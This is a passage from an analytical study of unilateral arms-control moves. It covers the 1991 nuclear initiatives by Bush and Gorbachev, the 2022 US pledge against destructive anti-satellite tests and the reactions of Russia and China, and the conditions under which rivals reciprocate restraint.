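The United States also gave up less than the number of warheads implies. Before Bush began to plan his initiative, it had already dropped its programmes to modernise nuclear artillery shells and tactical ballistic missiles. NATO had cut its theatre nuclear weapons by more than a third over the previous decade. In the Gulf War in early 1991, American forces had shown how much they could do with precise conventional weapons. The Senate had just refused money for the missiles that Bush cancelled. Scowcroft told NATO's secretary-general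 that a planned nuclear missile for tactical aircraft would also be cancelled, and called it "a terrible program". The federal deficit was $200 billion in 1990 and growing, so the savings were welcome.

All this gives the selection argument some force, because a rival learns little when a state gives up weapons it no longer wants. Cheney's and Wolfowitz's objections are evidence against the argument, because officials rarely defend weapons they think are worthless. But Cheney's staff valued these weapons largely for their effect on allies.

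On paper, the Soviet Union gave up more than the United States. US analysts estimated that it would destroy between 4,000 and 9,000 warheads, leaving its army with no nuclear weapons, and move another 1,300 to 2,800 naval warheads to central storage. Soviet negotiators had hoped to trade their large superiority in ground-based weapons for cuts in Western aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs, but Gorbachev gave up that bargaining chip.

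The same analysts thought that giving up the weapons would do Moscow little harm. Soviet planners had meant to use them in a large offensive deep into Western Europe, but by the autumn of 1991 the Warsaw Pact, Moscow's military alliance, had dissolved and Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe. The strategic measures were an even smaller sacrifice. The Defense Intelligence Agency expected them to have minimal effect on Soviet strategic capabilities. Of the 503 missiles, 326 were of an old single-warhead type, and the Soviets said 126 of those were already off alert.

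Moscow expected to save money as well. In an October 1991 memorandum, published in translation by the National Security Archive as *Reference on expected reductions of defense allocations* (1991), Vitaly Katayev estimated savings of 12,150 million roubles and new spending of 1,117 million on work such as dismantling weapons, for a net saving of 11,033 million. The total covers everything Gorbachev announced on 5 October, including the troop cut, so tactical weapons account for only part of it.

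The dollar value of the Soviet savings depends almost entirely on the exchange rate. Bidgood and Revill give $262.7 million, which implies about 42 roubles to the dollar. At the official commercial rate of 1991, a little under two roubles to the dollar, the same number of roubles comes to about $6 billion. Neither rate reliably reflects what Soviet soldiers and factories cost. The figure is better evidence of what officials were thinking. Bidgood and Revill suggest that such savings may have helped to win over sceptics in Moscow, who could see that the country was short of money whether or not they trusted Bush.

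### Whether Moscow would have cut anyway

The number of short-range missile launchers in active Soviet units had already fallen by 20% since 1989 as troops withdrew and units disbanded. Gorbachev had also proposed naval cuts to Bush at their Malta summit in December 1989. The National Security Archive points out that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. On naval weapons, it is therefore at least as accurate to say that Bush was responding to Gorbachev, almost two years later, as the reverse.

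In November 1991, the US analysts judged that without Bush's speech the Soviet government would almost certainly have held out the prospect of talks on tactical weapons, partly to justify keeping all nuclear weapons under central control. Such talks would probably have been slow, because the two sides had spent months disputing what the talks should cover and Soviet officials had not settled whether to count missiles, launchers or warheads. Bush's speech encouraged Moscow to concentrate on warheads, and Gorbachev promised to destroy weapons that his negotiators had meant to trade.

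These analysts were judging their own government's initiative, and nobody can test their account of what Moscow would otherwise have done. But the timing supports them, since Gorbachev announced no cuts of his own in the about five weeks between the coup and Bush's speech.

In its reply, Moscow agreed to destroy weapons that had become useless or dangerous to it, but rejected the proposal on multi-warhead ICBMs, which it suspected was a trick. If American restraint had made Moscow more trusting in general, it should also have softened on the weapons it valued most. Bush probably made the Soviet cuts faster and deeper than they would otherwise have been, and gave Gorbachev political cover for them. It is harder to show that he changed what Soviet leaders wanted or what they believed about the United States.

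### The second round and its successors

By January 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Yeltsin governed Russia. In his State of the Union address on 28 January, Bush announced that the United States would stop building the B-2 bomber after 20 aircraft. He also ended production of the Peacekeeper, the newest American ICBM, and of new warheads for submarine missiles. He offered to scrap the existing Peacekeepers, leave one warhead on each Minuteman missile and cut the warheads on submarine missiles by about a third if the former Soviet republics gave up all their multi-warhead ICBMs. The offer partly addressed a complaint Soviet officials had made in October about American missiles at sea.

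Yeltsin replied the next day. Russia would stop building two types of heavy bomber and would carry out the promise to destroy ground-launched tactical warheads. He gave figures for some of Gorbachev's vaguer promises, saying Russia would destroy a third of its naval tactical weapons and half of its warheads for air-defence missiles. He added a promise to destroy half of its nuclear bombs for tactical aircraft, and proposed that each side keep only 2,000 to 2,500 strategic warheads. Part of this predated Bush's speech. The Defense Intelligence Agency had reported in October that Yeltsin and his advisers had their own plan, which would cut strategic weapons by two-thirds, while Gorbachev proposed cutting them by half.

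The conditional part of the exchange became the START II treaty, which Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993 to ban multi-warhead ICBMs. Bidgood and Revill credit the initiatives with helping to prepare the way for it. But START II needed ratification on both sides and never entered into force. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, after the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. By then, as far as outsiders could tell, the two governments had carried out most of their unilateral cuts.

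Cooperation on nuclear security lasted longer. In his September speech Bush had proposed talks on storing, transporting and dismantling warheads safely, and Moscow accepted. US analysts expected Soviet officials to ask for technical help and perhaps money. In December 1991 Congress allowed the government to spend up to $400 million of defence funds on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. This began the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which supplied Russia with equipment such as secure railway wagons and containers for warheads.

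The last tactical warheads left Ukraine for Russia in May 1992. Bush had announced his initiative about eight months earlier because he feared that control of such weapons could be lost, and the withdrawal resolved that concern.

### Compliance without inspectors

Gorbachev gave Bush a timetable on 29 October 1991. Chernyaev (1991), in *Excerpt from the Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary*, kept a copy of the paper. Moscow would take tactical weapons off the fleet in eight or nine months and would finish destroying each class of weapon by these dates:

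| Weapons | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Naval tactical weapons | 1995 |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | 1996 |
| Nuclear mines | 1998 |
| Tactical missile warheads and artillery shells | 2000 |

The paper set deadlines but gave no numbers of tactical warheads and did not provide for inspections. Washington could not supply the numbers itself, because its high estimate of the Soviet stock was twice its low one. If the Soviet Union had begun with 15,000 warheads and destroyed half of them, it would have had as many left as if it had begun with 7,500 and destroyed none. Even a perfect American count in 2000 would not have shown which had happened.

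Some of the promises were also vague. Gorbachev said that Moscow would destroy "part" of its naval and air-defence warheads. Almost any number would have met that promise until Yeltsin specified fractions. US analysts could not tell whether central storage meant the large national depots, far from the ports and airfields, or whether those depots had room for the warheads.

In April 2000 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that Russia had destroyed a third of its naval tactical munitions and half of its air-defence warheads and aircraft bombs. He said it had almost finished destroying its tactical missile warheads, artillery shells and mines. By his account, the work was close to schedule for missiles and shells and two years late for mines. Russia offered no proof of these claims, and the American threat reduction programme did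 not supply any, because Russia never let Americans watch it take warheads apart.

In October 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said publicly that Russia had not fully met its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry answered that Russia had practically carried out the initiatives, and that they were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The initiatives were indeed not legally binding, but raising this point weakened the ministry's claim to have carried them out, because a government that had finished the work would have had little reason to argue about whether it was obliged to do it.

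The strongest grounds for suspicion concern the army's missiles. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised to destroy all of their nuclear warheads, but in March 2023 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had given Belarus Iskander missiles, a short-range ground-launched type, and that they could carry nuclear warheads. Outsiders cannot tell whether Russia never finished destroying the old warheads or destroyed them and later made new ones, which would mean it kept the letter of the 1991 promise for a time and then reversed it.

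Even so, the Russian arsenal of tactical weapons has shrunk greatly. Hans Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that Russia had nearly 1,500 non-strategic warheads, while the US government has published a range of 1,000 to 2,000. Compared with the 1991 estimate, these figures imply a reduction of between 73% (from 7,500 to 2,000) and 93% (from 15,000 to 1,000). The initiatives did not cause the whole decline, because many of the old warheads would have reached the end of their working lives anyway. Nor did the initiatives stop Russia from replacing some of the old warheads.

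The United States carried out its part more openly, but kept the option of reversing it. It stored the warheads for its naval cruise missiles until the government found them redundant in a 2010 review and decided to retire them, as Sokov and Potter record. In 2023 Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy.

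## The US pledge of 2022 to stop destructive anti-satellite missile tests

Russia and China disputed what the American pledge of 2022 left out and why the United States had made it. Verification played little part in the dispute because no state can hide the destruction of a satellite, whereas the difficulty of verifying the Russian cuts of 1991 had left them in doubt.

### How a missile strike litters an orbit

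A direct-ascent missile climbs into a satellite's path and collides with it at several kilometres per second, which breaks both apart without any need for an explosive. Most of the satellite's fragments keep close to its original speed, so they stay in orbit and gradually spread into a band around the Earth that other satellites have to cross. Traces of atmosphere slow the fragments until they fall and burn up. In the lowest orbits that takes weeks or months, but several hundred kilometres higher, where the air is far thinner, it can take decades.

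Ground trackers could follow pieces of the target from Russia's latest test that were larger than a tennis ball, but a piece one centimetre across can disable a working satellite, according to Breaking Defense's *US pledges no destructive ASAT missile tests, urges international norm*. An aluminium ball of that size weighs about 1.4 grams. At 10 kilometres per second, a common closing speed in low orbit, it hits with about 70 kilojoules, as much as a 1.5-tonne car at 35 kilometres per hour.

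In January 2007 China hit one of its own weather satellites about 850 kilometres up. The test created more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing by Secure World Foundation, a US group that works on the sustainable use of space. In 2008 the United States struck a failed intelligence satellite that was already falling back towards Earth. This target was much lower, and the debris re-entered the atmosphere sooner. India's 2019 test also hit a low target and created hundreds of fragments, but only one trackable piece remained by April 2022, according to Panda and Silverstein's *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* (2022).

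On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite, at an altitude of about 480 kilometres. That is less than 100 kilometres above the International Space Station and the Chinese station Tiangong, and a similar distance below many commercial satellites, as Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* (2022) explained. Trackers soon found 1,500 pieces of debris and eventually more than 1,800. The seven people aboard the International Space Station, two of them Russian, took shelter in their return capsules, and in June 2022 the station had to change course to avoid the debris.

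By early 2026, tests by all four countries had produced 6,904 catalogued fragments, 2,773 of them still in orbit, according to Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026). About nine-tenths of the fragments still in orbit seem to come from China's 2007 test.

### What the pledge rules out

The White House said that the United States "commits not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile ...". John Hill of the Defense Department and Eric Desautels of the State Department explained the wording later that week at a think-tank event in Washington, and the transcript is titled *Tracking Developments in Counterspace Weapons* (CSIS). Hill said a test is destructive if it breaks up a satellite in orbit, and that the term follows a definition of break-ups that space agencies already respected.

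The pledge does not mention debris. Hill explained that ordinary space operations also create debris, and that a word such as "harmful" would invite argument, since Russia had already claimed that the debris from its 2021 test was harmless. The administration also wanted to keep developing missile defences. An interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can also hit a low satellite, so a ban on anti-satellite technology would also have covered missile defences.

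| Activity | Does the pledge rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Breaking up a satellite with a direct-ascent missile in a test | Yes |
| Developing or possessing such missiles | No |
| Firing one at an empty point in space | No |
| Testing missile-defence interceptors against missiles | No |
| Destroying a satellite in war | No |
| Testing satellites that attack other satellites (co-orbital weapons) | No |
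| Testing or using lasers and jammers | No |

The pledge does not cover most anti-satellite tests. Two experts at the Secure World Foundation, quoted in Breaking Defense, counted 26 anti-satellite tests in space by the United States, Russia, China and India between 2005 and the start of 2022. Five of these destroyed a satellite, so the pledge would have allowed at least the other 21. Russia fired its Nudol missile at empty points in space several times before it hit Cosmos 1408, and the pledge still allows the United States to run tests that don't hit anything.

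The pledge also leaves a gap by covering only "testing." The George W. Bush administration described the 2008 strike as a safety measure against a falling satellite, but most outside experts saw it as a display of anti-satellite capability. A future government that shot down a satellite in similar circumstances could argue that the strike was not a test.

### What Washington gave up

The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, and Panda and Silverstein observed that the moratorium largely formalized American practice since then. The 2008 strike had already shown that a modified ship-based interceptor could destroy a satellite. The Secure World Foundation testified that the United States has no acknowledged anti-satellite missile in service but could also use its larger ground-based interceptors against satellites in low orbit.

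American officials stressed how little they were giving up. "We're not disarming," Hill said. Harris told her audience at a California space base that the administration had proposed the largest single increase in military space capability in the nation's history (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Ongoing Work to Establish Norms*, 2022). A senior defence official told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon was "out stumping for" the pledge, which suggests that it placed little value on the tests. In July 2021, before the Russian test, the defence secretary had already told American space operators to limit long-lived debris.

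The United States also stood to gain if other states stopped testing, because its armed forces and economy depend heavily on satellites. The Secure World Foundation considers anti-satellite missiles poor weapons because everyone can see who fired one, the debris threatens the attacker's own satellites, and destroying a single satellite achieves less now that militaries rely on large networks of them. An American government with hostile plans could therefore have made the same pledge.

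Washington did give up some freedom, because it can no longer test an improved interceptor on a real satellite without publicly breaking its word. No administration since Jimmy Carter's had accepted any formal limit of this kind, and Michael Gleason, a retired Air Force officer, called the pledge "a huge unilateral commitment". Kimball (2022) recalled in *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* that the United States had for many years resisted binding limits on anti-satellite weapons, partly to protect its ground-based missile defences and a possible system of orbiting interceptors. The 2022 pledge was not binding and restricted neither system, so it overcame less of that resistance than its novelty suggests.

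Panda and Silverstein expected domestic critics to say that Washington should not have given up the option, because Russia and China would not follow. They argued that the United States was unlikely to want anti-satellite missiles anyway, since other weapons would be better for deterring or coercing a rival.

Other critics thought the pledge did too little. Arms control advocates and space scientists had long wanted a treaty banning the weapons themselves. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Ready for lift-off?* (2022), an article in a Canadian disarmament magazine, welcomed the moratorium but suggested adding limits on other kinds of tests and on space-based missile-defence interceptors. Bleddyn Bowen, a British specialist in space policy, called it "something of an 'easy win' for the US" and warned that states which have tested a weapon find it easy to ban tests for others.

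The evidence favours those who thought the United States gave up too little. But a pledge that gives up little can still be useful if its purpose is to reduce debris, because satellite operators benefit whenever a country refrains from a test, whatever its motive.

### How Moscow and Beijing answered

Russia's first reaction was milder than its later votes suggest. Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, told Russia's Sputnik news agency that the pledge was "a step in the right direction", according to EurAsian Times' *'Stop The Hypocritical Practice'*. He asked whether Washington would now respond to a Russian moratorium on medium-range missiles by promising not to deploy such missiles anywhere. He also called on it to return to talks on a treaty against placing weapons in space, and pointed out that the United States had already completed anti-satellite tests.

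The missile moratorium, which did not concern satellites, was a unilateral Russian halt that the United States had not matched. In February 2019, a day after the United States announced its withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Russia promised not to deploy missiles of that range in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States, which accused Russia of having violated the treaty, showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022, Dmitry Stefanovich writes in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study. Ryabkov was in effect asking the United States to respond to this moratorium before Russia responded to the American pledge on anti-satellite tests. Russia ended the missile moratorium in August 2025.

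The day after Harris's speech, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin asked why the United States had not also promised never to use anti-satellite weapons, or to stop testing co-orbital ones and missile-defence interceptors that could hit satellites. He urged Washington to stop "the hypocritical practice of expanding unilateral military superiority in the name of arms control" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on April 19, 2022*).

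Wang also asked about air-launched missiles, assuming that the pledge covered only those fired from the ground. The American text contains no such limit, and the Secure World Foundation counts the US strike of 1985, which used a missile launched from a fighter aircraft, as a direct-ascent test. His other questions were about real gaps. In May, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, similarly complained at the United Nations that the pledge did not mention the development, deployment or use of weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *China warns US against attempts to dominate outer space*. He added that China welcomed arms control that truly prevented an arms race in space, but opposed attempts to use arms control to gain a military advantage.

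By the end of the year, China and Russia were both arguing that the pledge discriminated against states without anti-satellite missiles. According to The Ploughshares Monitor, China insisted that the United States was not "giving anything up", and Russia said that "certain states won't have a shield while others still have a sword". But both countries had already destroyed satellites with their own missiles, so joining would have left them with the same proven capability as the United States. Their argument therefore explains the reluctance of a country such as Pakistan better than their own.

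Russia and China preferred a treaty they had drafted in 2008, which would ban weapons in space and the use or threat of force against objects there. Wang said it would also deal with anti-satellite missile tests, but it is hard to see how, since a state that shoots down its own satellite from the ground doesn't place a weapon in space or obviously use force against anyone. Panda and Silverstein note that both governments refuse to count direct-ascent missiles as space weapons. The United States objects to the draft's definitions and scope and says nobody could verify compliance. The treaty would also limit orbiting interceptors, which the United States might one day want. The pledge limits tests of anti-satellite missiles, and Russia and China have missiles built for that purpose while the United States does not.

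American officials gave Russia and China grounds for suspicion. A UN working group on threats in space was due to hold its first substantive meeting on 9 May 2022, and Desautels said the announcement was timed to influence it. He wanted to "reshape the conversation beyond Russia and China's flawed draft treaty", which he said was designed to constrain the United States. He listed the governments that Washington was consulting, mostly allies, along with many non-aligned countries, but did not mention Russia or China. Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have made a private approach to Moscow difficult, but by Desautels's account China had no more warning than Russia.

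### Resolution 77/41

Desautels had already suggested a UN resolution to put political pressure on any state planning a destructive test. The United States submitted a draft in October 2022. The UN General Assembly's *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), known as resolution 77/41, has no legal force but calls on all states to commit not to conduct such tests. It describes this commitment as "an urgent, initial measure" and mentions further moratoria and binding agreements as possible later steps.

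On 1 November the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 154 votes to 8, with 10 abstentions. Russia, China, Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria voted against it (UN General Assembly First Committee, 2022). The full Assembly adopted it on 7 December by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. The ninth vote against came from the Central African Republic, which had supported the draft in committee.

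The opponents argued that the resolution did little to prevent an arms race because the United States already had the capability (Foye and Hernández 2022, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*). India, the only other country to have destroyed a satellite with a missile, abstained in the committee and maintained that its own test had been responsible. Pakistan also abstained and called the text "piecemeal".

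Some states with no such weapons shared part of China's complaint. Sri Lanka abstained because the draft covered only tests of direct-ascent missiles and left out research, production and use. Mexico voted in favour but regretted that the text contained no express prohibition. Israel supported the draft but rejected the paragraph that mentioned binding agreements, so stricter wording would probably have lost some votes.

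On the same afternoon, the committee passed a Russian resolution encouraging states to promise not to be the first to place weapons in space. The vote was 123 to 50, with the United States and most of its allies against. Switzerland abstained and said that Russia's recent tests were inconsistent with the resolution's aim. Russia had made this promise unilaterally in 2004, and the United States had responded much as Russia now responded to the American pledge.

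### Where the pledge stands now

Canada made the same commitment as the United States in May 2022, New Zealand followed in July, and Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea joined in September and October, according to Arms Control Today's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By November 2024, 38 countries had made the pledge, including the United States, according to Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023), a page the foundation updates. Russia's pledge on placing weapons in space had a similar number of adherents, 37, by October 2025. None of the 37 countries that joined the US pledge had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and most countries lack the means to do so.

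No country is known to have conducted a destructive anti-satellite missile test between the pledge and the end of February 2026, the cutoff for the Secure World Foundation's latest survey. Debris counts are consistent with this. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* gave a count from 2023 of more than 6,850 fragments, and the 2026 total is only about 50 higher. A new test at anything but the lowest altitudes would probably have added far more.

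The absence of destructive tests since the pledge is weak evidence that it restrained anyone, because such tests were already rare. China, the United States, India and Russia carried out four between them in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021. If tests occurred at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none from April 2022 to February 2026 would be a little more than one in three.

Meanwhile, rivals have expanded activities that the pledge does not cover. CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* describes increasingly sophisticated close manoeuvres by Chinese satellites and large-scale jamming by Russia and Iran. There are also reports that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor. However, the Secure World Foundation found that states had used only non-destructive means against space systems in wartime.

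It is unclear whether the Trump administration still holds to the pledge, which it inherited from President Biden. In early 2025 the Secure World Foundation urged the new administration to keep it, arguing that debris would hurt the United States more than its adversaries. The United States has held no destructive test since, but this may reflect either a continuing commitment or no wish to test. Tests of interceptors for Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, would not break the pledge as long as they targeted only missiles.

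Other governments have sought a legally binding commitment. France, which has never conducted such a test, said in April 2022 that it would keep seeking a binding ban. In 2025 Italy proposed that the UN disarmament committee consider making the commitment legally binding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* describes UN space talks in July at which some states again suggested a binding ban, but governments still disagreed about which weapons to regulate and how to verify the rules.

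In November 2023 the Secure World Foundation launched a statement for space companies to sign in support of national commitments against destructive tests (*SWF Releases Space Industry Statement in Support of International Commitments*, 2023). By January 2025, 54 companies from 17 countries had signed it, including 22 from the United States. These companies have an interest in protecting their satellites, but they do not decide whether governments conduct tests.

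### A norm without the main rivals

Two contributors to the annex of Bidgood and Revill's study draw different lessons from this record. Sarah Erickson argues that the moratorium has grown from one country's declaration into a subject of multilateral work, and that a norm can develop even though the other major space powers have not joined. She cites the states that helped shape the resolution, Italy's proposal and the companies. A 2022 commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, went further and said that a norm had already emerged.

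The number of supporters is a poor measure of such a norm, because most of them had no test to give up. A norm matters when a state that wants to test decides against it for fear of the reaction. The resolution may have helped by making a public reaction more likely. Desautels said that many countries shared the concern about the Russian debris in 2021 but would not criticise Russia publicly. In December 2022, 155 governments put on record that all states should forgo such tests, so they would find it harder to explain staying silent about another one. Erickson recommends repeating the resolution, as Russia does with its own. Russia has presented its resolution almost every year since 2014 and gained two more pledges in 2025, while only one resolution backs Washington's commitment.

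Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, thinks Moscow and Beijing now oppose a sensible measure more strongly if Washington proposes it than if a third party does, and he gives the anti-satellite pledge as an example. He recommends that the United States let other states, particularly in the Global South, lead future efforts and take the credit.

The committee's decisions in November 2022 give Zhao some support. It adopted a general resolution on preventing an arms race in space, sponsored by Egypt and Sri Lanka, without a vote. The United States supported a Russian text on transparency in space but declined to co-sponsor it because of Russia's war in Ukraine, so authorship evidently mattered to Washington too. But general texts are easier to accept than a specific limit on weapons, so these cases don't show that Russia and China would have accepted a test ban proposed by another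 country.

Russia and China's main objections are older than the pledge. They had backed their own treaty since 2008, and they wanted limits on American missile defence that the United States would not accept from any country. That November they also voted against a British decision on responsible behaviour in space, so their resistance extended at least to proposals from close American allies. Italy's proposal will not settle the question, because Italy belongs to NATO. It would be a better test of Zhao's explanation if Indonesia or Brazil, which both voted for resolution 77/41, proposed the same ban.

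## What decided the outcome: cost, timing or trust

Eight days after George H. W. Bush announced cuts to tactical nuclear weapons, Moscow announced comparable ones. Gorbachev halted nuclear tests for 19 months, but Reagan did not follow, and Russia and China have still not matched the American anti-satellite pledge. One view is that a rival responds most readily to the largest sacrifice. Sceptics of that view would expect it to respond only when stopping suits it anyway, for example because it has just finished a round of weapons development. The outcome may also have depended on whether the governments already trusted each other, or on whether one told the other privately before going public.

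In the table, "favourable" means that a factor should have made a matching response more likely, if the explanation behind it is right.

| Factor | Soviet test halt, 1985 | US nuclear initiatives, 1991 | US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the first mover | Favourable: delayed new weapons, more so each month | Mixed: thousands of warheads, many of little further use | Unfavourable: very little |
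| Stage of weapons development | Unfavourable: US build-up under way, Soviet one slowing | Favourable: both build-ups ending | Unfavourable: Russia and China had purpose-built missiles, the US did not |
| Relations beforehand | Unfavourable: poor, though improving | Favourable: good | Unfavourable: war in Ukraine, rivalry with China |
| Private notice | Mixed: a letter one day ahead | Favourable: a briefing and a call the same day | Unfavourable: none known |
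| Did the rival believe it? | The public and Congress did more than the administration | Gorbachev did, many of his officials did not | It attacked the motive and the gaps |
| Comparable restraint? | No | Yes | No |

Moscow accepted Bush's good faith far more readily than Washington accepted Gorbachev's, even though Gorbachev's move was the greater sacrifice. Soviet officials thought in 1986 that their halt in nuclear testing was letting the United States pull ahead, while Bush's military advisers had already written off many of the tactical nuclear weapons he scrapped. The size of the sacrifice still had some influence, since Russia and China could object that the 2022 American pledge on anti-satellite missile tests gave up little.

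### Too many causes for three cases

Bidgood and Revill compared the moves of 1985 and 1991 with Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, and treated the anti-satellite pledge only in an annex. They drew eight findings:

- States act alone when a problem is urgent or joint action is out of reach, as well as to promote disarmament.
- They find it hard to convince a rival that they are sincere.
- The way they announce a step affects how the rival reads it.
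- Responses often come late or by an indirect route.
- Restraint has better prospects once weapons programmes have levelled off.
- Domestic politics shape both the offer and the reply.
- A fair amount of trust must already exist if the rival is to read the signal correctly.
- Leaders matter. Gorbachev was almost unknown in Washington in 1985, but by 1991 Bush had dealt with him for six years.

Bidgood and Revill offer these as hypotheses and warn that three American and Soviet examples cannot support general rules. Some of the eight are weaker than others. Bidgood and Revill say it is unclear how far the state of weapons development influenced the 1991 initiatives. They also report that the Soviet Union had no new strategic missiles in development at the time, but their list of Gorbachev's cuts includes a small mobile missile whose development he stopped.

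The larger difficulty in isolating a cause is that almost every condition was favourable in 1991. Washington and Moscow had jointly called for an arms embargo on Iraq in August 1990, finished destroying their intermediate-range missiles in May 1991 and signed START in July. Both countries' arms build-ups were ending, Bush and Gorbachev knew each other well, and Bush telephoned Gorbachev before announcing the US cuts. Bidgood and Revill cannot tell whether the personal approach, the good relationship or the size of the cuts best explains the Soviet reply, and suspect that all three helped. Three cases can cover at most three of the 16 possible combinations of four yes-or-no factors, which is too few to separate the factors' effects.

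A few cases can still refute a strong claim. For instance, Moscow made a real sacrifice when it halted nuclear tests in 1985 and got no response, so a sacrifice alone is not enough to bring one. Moratoria outside the three cases allow more checks of this kind.

### Gorbachev's second test halt

Gorbachev declared another halt to nuclear testing on 5 October 1991, for one year, as part of his reply to Bush. This halt is useful to compare with the 1985 halt because the activity, the leader and the request to Washington were the same.

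Gorbachev had little to give up this time, because the Soviet Union had not tested for almost a year when he announced his halt. In 1985 he had interrupted an active programme. The Soviet Union had held most of its tests in Kazakhstan, but public anger forced that site to close after an underground explosion leaked in February 1989, as von Hippel (2019) recounts in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*. Testing moved to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where the Soviet Union managed only one explosion, on 24 October 1990, amid international protests.

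Boris Yeltsin confirmed the halt and repeated the call for the United States to join. According to Peace Magazine, he also signed a decree to prepare for new Arctic tests in case the United States refused. France declared its own one-year halt on 8 April 1992, which apparently surprised its armed forces, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021).

Members of Congress from both parties responded with a bill to stop American tests for a year. Congress attached a modified version, the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, to an energy spending bill, and Bush signed it in October 1992, "very reluctantly" in von Hippel's words. The law suspended testing for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 tests to fix specific safety or reliability problems, and required all testing to end by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped by then.

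The United States ignored the 1985 Soviet test halt but responded to the 1991 one, which required less sacrifice. If von Hippel is right that the Soviet and Russian halts prompted the American law, a rival can respond to restraint that involves hardly any sacrifice. Private notice does not explain the difference either, because Gorbachev gave more of it in 1985. He wrote to Reagan a day before announcing that halt, but in 1991 he phoned Bush with a summary only about an hour before his broadcast.

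Trust between the presidents was high in 1991, but it did not persuade Bush to stop testing. Congress made the decision to stop. Its Democratic leaders had wanted a test ban for years, and the Soviet collapse had removed much of the case against one. A foreign moratorium gave them a better argument at home, as it had in 1986. A rival government can therefore reciprocate even if its leader has not changed his mind.

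In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao credits the Reagan administration with engaging Moscow on verification after the 1985 halt, and thinks this work helped make the American halt of 1992 possible. Von Hippel also thinks the 1985 halt had a substantial effect on Western public opinion. If Zhao is right, Gorbachev's sacrifice in halting tests did get a response, but seven years later. This explanation is plausible, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because over a long enough period one can credit almost any initiative with some success.

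### States that stopped when they had finished

The years after 1992 offer better evidence on weapons development. In the spring of 1993 the American weapons laboratories asked for all 15 tests the law allowed, including three for Britain. Hazel O'Leary, President Bill Clinton's energy secretary, called a meeting to ask whether they were necessary. Von Hippel, a physicist who spoke against the tests there, recalls that the only new safety feature on offer was one the navy had rejected, and that the laboratories seemed to have no specific doubts about the weapons' reliability. The director of one laboratory then said, in effect, that they could accept an end to testing if they kept the same funding.

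On 3 July 1993, Clinton extended the US moratorium on nuclear tests. The White House set minimum funding of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme, and the laboratories invested in powerful computers and in experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. These gave the United States a substitute for testing, which made the moratorium much easier to maintain.

Clinton also warned that if another country broke the moratorium, he would prepare to resume testing. China tested three months later, on 5 October 1993, and carried out eight tests before it finished in July 1996. France resumed testing with a final series of six in 1995 and 1996. The United States, Russia and Britain did not resume testing. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996, and China and France both signed it after their final tests.

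These dates fit the sceptics' explanation better than one based on trust. France, an American ally, resumed testing, while Russia, the United States' main enemy until a few years earlier, did not. The countries that wanted more tests carried them out before accepting the ban.

India and Pakistan likewise both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and have not tested since. Each observes its own national moratorium, and no treaty backs either one. Rabia Akhtar, another contributor to the annex, points out that these moratoria have survived repeated crises while both countries rapidly modernised their forces. Their arsenals had not levelled off, so Bidgood and Revill's condition may be broader than necessary. It seems enough that both states can do without the particular activity they are giving up.

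A state that stops testing because it has finished its tests reveals little about its intentions, but its moratorium can last for other reasons. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, and specialists agreed that new American tests would lead other countries to test and catch up, as Losey (2025) reported in *Experts*. A country that has learned more from testing than its rivals has a selfish reason to keep everyone's test sites closed.

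### Restraint between governments that distrust each other

Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles, declared in February 2019, supports the view that trust has to come first. Moscow did much of what researchers who study unilateral measures recommend. Shortly before the declaration, it displayed the disputed missile to foreign officials, though most NATO governments seem to have ignored the event. That September, President Vladimir Putin wrote to the leaders of several dozen states and the heads of NATO and the European Union, saying he was open to discussing verification. In October 2020 he offered mutual inspections.

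The United States did not take up the offer, and Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. Distrust was an obvious obstacle, since Washington had little reason to believe a promise not to deploy such missiles from a government it accused of violating the treaty on them. The timing was also unfavourable, because the United States was developing and testing missiles that the treaty had banned until 2019, and it had little wish to limit them again.

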